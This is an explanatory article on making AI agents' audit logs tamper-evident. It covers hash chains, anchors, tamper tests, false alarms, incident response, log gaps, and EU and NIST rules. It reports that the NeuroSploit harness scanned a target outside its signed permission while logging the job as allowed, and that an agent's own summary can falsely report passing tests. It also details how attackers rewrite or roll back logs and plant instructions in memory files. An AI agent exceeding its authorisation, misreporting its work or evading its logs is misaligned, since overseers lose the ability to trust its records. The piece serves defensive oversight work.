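The copy needs its own keys, log name and anchor store, and its payment tool should connect to a dummy bank. Tests against the real anchor store would leave false heads in it, and files uploaded to the real bucket would stay there for a year.

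Suppose the test log has 25 entries, with anchors at 10 and 20. The tester runs the verifier on the untouched log, which must pass, and then makes one change at a time, restoring the clean copy after each. They try each change first from the account an attacker would probably have, where the permissions should block it, and then as root. The root attempt tests whether the checks work once an attacker gets past the permissions.

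| Change made as root | Expected result | Protection responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the amount in entry 7 | The check fails at entry 7 | Hash chain |
| Remove entry 7 | The check fails at the entry that followed it | Hash chain |
| Swap entries 7 and 8 | The check fails where entry 7 used to be | Hash chain |
| Insert a second copy of entry 7 | The check fails at the copy | Hash chain |
| Delete entries 16 to 25 | The links pass, but the log has 15 entries and the latest anchor has 20 | Anchor |
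| Alter entry 7 and recompute every later hash | The links pass, but the head at entry 10 differs from the anchor | Anchor |
| Restore a snapshot of the machine from entry 12 | The links pass, but the log is shorter than the latest anchor | Anchor, or a hardware counter |
| Raise the amount of an approved payment | The executor refuses to pay | Approval binding |
| Create a missing settings file with a harmless start-up hook | The launcher refuses to start the harness, and the hook never runs | Known-good list |

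The tester should also alter the last entry, which SafeClaw's log design left without a hash. After the snapshot test, the tester should let the restored agent run until its log again has more than 20 entries. The entry count then looks normal, and only the old anchor at entry 20 exposes the rollback.

A snapshot of the files kept by waxseal, a Python logging library, contains an earlier log key along with the matching log and tags. Restoring all three should pass waxseal's own checks unless the verifier has an outside record of the log's head or count, although the documentation claims that the changing key "cannot be rolled back".

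One attack, rewriting entries 21 to 25, should succeed, because those entries are still in the exposure window and the anchors can't reveal the change. On a running copy, the tester can measure how old an entry must be before a rewrite causes an alarm, and compare that age with the calculated window. Finally, the tester should disconnect the anchor store and confirm that the verifier reports it couldn't finish the check.

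### Tests of a penetration-testing harness

*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) describes a similar set of tests for harnesses that let a language model look for weaknesses in a client's systems. The client may later dispute what the agent did. The seven tests remove, alter or reorder a record, substitute a piece of evidence, swap the token that authorises the work, truncate the log, and rebuild the whole chain.

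Dos Santos ran some of these tests on an 18 September 2026 version of NeuroSploit, an open-source harness that dos Santos also develops. The software detected altered, removed and reordered records. The paper reports no results for the other four tests. It states that a rebuilt chain is detectable only with anchoring turned on. NeuroSploit's anchoring exists only as a design, so dos Santos rates the audit log as only partly meeting the requirement.

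The paper requires anchoring only for the rebuild test and expects a verifier to detect truncation without it. An ordinary hash chain can't detect truncation without an anchor, so anyone who uses the list should turn anchoring on for both tests. The three tests that passed cover only an attacker who doesn't recompute the hashes.

Running the tests was still worthwhile. In a related test of authorisation, NeuroSploit scanned a target outside its signed permission and logged the start of the job as allowed, which reading the specification would not have revealed.

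### Telling false alarms from attacks

A failed check can have an innocent cause, but an attacker can imitate most innocent causes. An explanation therefore needs evidence the attacker couldn't have changed.

After a software update, every older entry may fail at once because the log format has changed. The verifier version for the old format should still pass those entries, and their heads should match the anchors. If the entries fail with that version too, the update isn't the cause.

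waxseal reports entries in a format it doesn't know as "unverifiable" instead of "broken". Its documentation explains why with an incident from August 2026. The agent-memory tool beads accidentally released a change to its database format. When the developers went back to the previous version, it refused to open the database, and the only way around this was to turn off the safety check entirely. The "unverifiable" result avoids that choice, but an attacker might edit an entry and label it with an unknown format to avoid the word "broken". Such an entry should count as an open question until a suitable verifier passes it.

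A power cut can leave half a line at the end of the log. The verifier may also find half a line if it reads the file while the log writer is adding an entry, so it should try again a few seconds later. After a power cut, everything before the half line should verify, and the hosting provider's records should show the interruption. If the log writer forces each entry onto the disk before anchoring it, a crash alone shouldn't leave fewer complete entries than the number recorded in the latest anchor. If entries are missing, there must be another explanation, such as a failed disk or a deletion.

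Log rotation causes alarms when the verifier treats each new file as the start of a new chain, or when it reads the files in the wrong order. Alphabetical sorting, for example, puts `log.10` before `log.2`. Once the files are sorted by entry number, the chain should verify and match the anchors. If an old file is missing, the retention schedule should show that it was due for deletion.

Restoring a backup looks exactly like a rollback attack, so before each planned restore the administrator should record the plan and the backup's entry count on another machine. An unrecorded restore counts as an incident until someone can account for it.

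Deleting personal data at someone's request also breaks the chain. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for agents, replaces the deleted entry with a marker called a tombstone, which contains the original entry's hash so that a verifier can accept the break. But anyone can calculate that hash without a key, so an attacker could replace an incriminating entry in the same way and cite privacy. A verifier should accept a tombstone only if the deletion request is on record elsewhere.

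Sharif also requires verifiers to flag any hash mismatch as tampering, although the same document lists crashes and damaged storage as possible causes. A log fails if its timestamps go backwards, which can happen when a computer corrects its clock. A message such as "mismatch at entry 812" would be more accurate, because it leaves the cause open.

### Who should run the check, and how often

The check should run on a machine that the agent's administrators don't control, and someone other than those administrators should be responsible for it. A verifier stored beside the log gives little protection, because an attacker with write access can replace it, and one with root access can control what it reads. The checking machine should therefore fetch the uploaded entries and the anchors directly from their stores, then compare them with a copy of the log from the agent's machine.

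Sharif recommends keeping a searchable copy of the log and an append-only copy controlled by a different party, and comparing the two hourly or daily. Hourly checks are practical for most agents, since a laptop can hash an hour's entries in well under a second. A day is the longest sensible interval for OpenClaw, because the runtime logs that could show a transcript was altered may be gone after 24 hours.

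How quickly the operator can respond depends on how often the check runs and how soon somebody reads the alarm. Suppose an attacker alters the log at 18:10 on Friday and an hourly check sends an email at 19:00. If nobody opens the mailbox until 9:00 on Monday, the attacker has had almost 63 hours. Running the check every minute would have sent the email about 50 minutes earlier, but nobody would have read it before Monday.

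For high-risk systems, Sharif's draft requires an alert within an hour of a chain break, but it doesn't make clear whether the hour starts at the break or at its discovery. It also doesn't require anyone to acknowledge the alert. The alert should go to a named person, then to a deputy if that person doesn't reply. Successful checks should also send a message, with the entry count and time, so that another machine can raise an alert when the messages stop. Every few months, someone should plant a fault in a test log without warning and measure how long a person takes to react.

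### When the anchor at entry 3,000 matches and the next does not

Suppose an agent writes five entries a second and its harness makes an anchor every minute. The harness makes the anchor for entry 3,000 at 14:10, then three more for entries 3,300, 3,600 and 3,900. The agent finishes at 14:13. At 15:00 the verifier finds that the head at entry 3,000 matches its anchor but the head at entry 3,300 doesn't.

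Entries 1 to 3,000 match what the harness had recorded by 14:10. The log differs from its 14:11 version somewhere in entries 3,001 to 3,300. The chain can't show that any entry after 3,000 is genuine, although many may be.

The later anchors can show when the edit happened. If the heads at 3,600 and 3,900 match the log on disk, the harness continued from the altered version, so the edit happened between 14:11 and 14:12. If neither matches, the harness was still anchoring the original log at 14:13, so the edit came later.

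The operator could respond as follows:

1. From another machine, revoke the agent's bank login and provider keys, and cut the agent's machine off from the network. Leave the machine running, because a shutdown would erase the contents of its memory and restarting OpenClaw could delete old runtime logs.
2. Copy the anchors and place a legal hold on the uploaded entries. Save the machine's memory and disk from outside, through the hosting system if possible. Store the hashes of these images elsewhere and work only on copies.
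3. On a clean machine, take the uploaded copies of entries 3,001 to 3,300 and check that they produce the anchored head. If they do, compare them with the log on disk to find what changed.
4. Replace every key that the compromised machine could read or use, including the logins for anchoring and uploading.
5. Reinstall the operating system and the harness, then restore the configuration from a reviewed, signed copy.
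6. Start a new log with a new identity. Its first entry should describe the incident and contain the last matching head of the old log.

Nobody should repair the old log by recomputing its hashes, because that would destroy evidence of what the attacker did. Sharif likewise requires operators to keep both the broken chain and any data they recover.

If there are no uploaded copies, the operator has to check each later entry against other records. A bank statement can confirm a payment, and the model provider's records can confirm when the agent made a request. The session transcript is weaker evidence because whoever changed the log could probably change the transcript too. Results from the suspect machine's own tools, including a clean malware scan, are also weak evidence.

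The break-in may have begun weeks before entry 3,000, since the attacker may have changed only the entries that would have exposed them. Last night's backup may contain a malicious hook, so the operator should restore settings and instructions from a backup made before the earliest sign of intrusion. Someone should read the agent's memory files for planted instructions before copying them over. All pending actions need new approval.

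The old public key is still useful for checking old entries, but a thief with the private key can sign new entries and give them old dates. The verifier should therefore trust the old key's signature only on entries that an anchor shows existed before the earliest possible theft.

### What a passing check leaves out

A passing check shows that the entries haven't changed since the harness recorded and anchored them, but the log may still be incomplete. In *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, Khare gives examples from AgentTrace, a tool Khare develops that records coding agents' sessions and can add a hash chain. Its recording hook may start after the session has begun, a child process may run outside the part AgentTrace observes, and a network request may bypass the proxy that records requests. In each case the log has no entry for the event, but its chain is still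 valid.

The operator can measure some of these gaps by having an agent carry out a known list of actions and counting how many appear in the log. Khare suggests mixing routine steps, such as editing a file and running a test, with awkward ones, such as a command that fails and runs again, an action that a control blocks, or a correction from a person. The list should also include starting a child process and sending a request that bypasses the proxy, since the log is likely to miss these. If 17 of 20 planned actions appear, the operator knows of three gaps, but there may be others among actions that nobody thought to test.

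The harness should also count entries it tried and failed to write. waxseal reports this count separately from the result of the chain check and distinguishes "none lost" from "not measured". An attacker who controls the harness can falsify the count.

An entry can also be false when it is written. "Test suite passed" might come from the test program's exit code or only from the agent's own summary, and the hash protects either one. Khare proposes labelling each fact as observed, inferred, missing or reconstructed, among other categories. When Khare wrote the post, AgentTrace didn't yet have a single measure of the quality of a session's evidence.

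The example log in Sharif's draft contains a mistake of this kind. One record is labeled "pre_execution", the label for records written before the tool call they describe. But it also gives the call's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could know until the call had finished. A verifier that checks the hashes and the required labels would still accept it. The operator could show that a record was written before the call by anchoring it and making the tool wait for the receipt.

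For agents above the lowest levels of trust, Sharif recommends having a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log. This stops the agent from leaving out its own actions, but only actions that pass through the gateway. If the operator controls both the agent and the gateway, a customer still has to trust the operator.

### What three official texts and proposals ask for

A rule that requires an agent to keep logs doesn't necessarily require anyone to protect them. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires logging. Protection is covered by control AU-9 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), NIST's catalogue of security measures for US federal systems, which many companies also use. Sharif's draft covers both logging and protection.

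| | AU-9 | Article 12 | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies to US federal systems | EU law, with duties starting in December 2027 or August 2028 | Individual proposal, expires 19 February 2027 |
| Recording events | Covered by other controls | Required for high-risk systems | Required, in a set format |
| Protecting the log | Required | Not mentioned | Hash chain required, outside copy of the final hash recommended |
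| Raising an alarm | Required when someone detects tampering | Not mentioned | Required within an hour for high-risk systems |
| Keeping the log | Covered by control AU-11 | Covered by Articles 19 and 26 | 12 months recommended for high-risk systems, 6 for others |

AU-9 requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Because it covers the tools, it also applies to the verifier. Storing logs on a separate system and protecting them cryptographically are optional additions to the basic control, but NIST includes both in its baseline for high-impact systems. AU-9 doesn't specify a hash chain or an anchor, so an organisation still has to decide which attackers its protection should withstand.

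In the European Commission's official text of the AI Act, *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system. A plain text file that any program can edit could meet this requirement. Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept for at least six months, but this doesn't prevent changes to them. The closest the Act comes to tamper protection is Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance.

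An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus changed the dates for these duties. National Law Review reports that it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the logging duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. A system on the market before its date is mostly exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

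Sharif's draft is unreliable on this law. The current version, dated 19 August 2026, still gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty. It also wrongly attributes to Article 12 a requirement to follow recognised standards and a six-month retention period.

The draft also has little official standing. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF's page for the first version lists Sharif's draft as an individual submission without a publication stream. It would be wrong to call a product "compliant with the IETF standard" because it follows this draft.

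A product that follows every mandatory part of the draft may still have only a local hash chain, which an attacker can rebuild. Sharif recommends storing a hash of each session in a separate append-only system, but the harness calculates that hash only when the session ends. An attacker could therefore rewrite a day-long session at any time before it ends. A buyer who wants protection against a full rewrite should ask for regular anchors during the session and for the result of the rebuild test.
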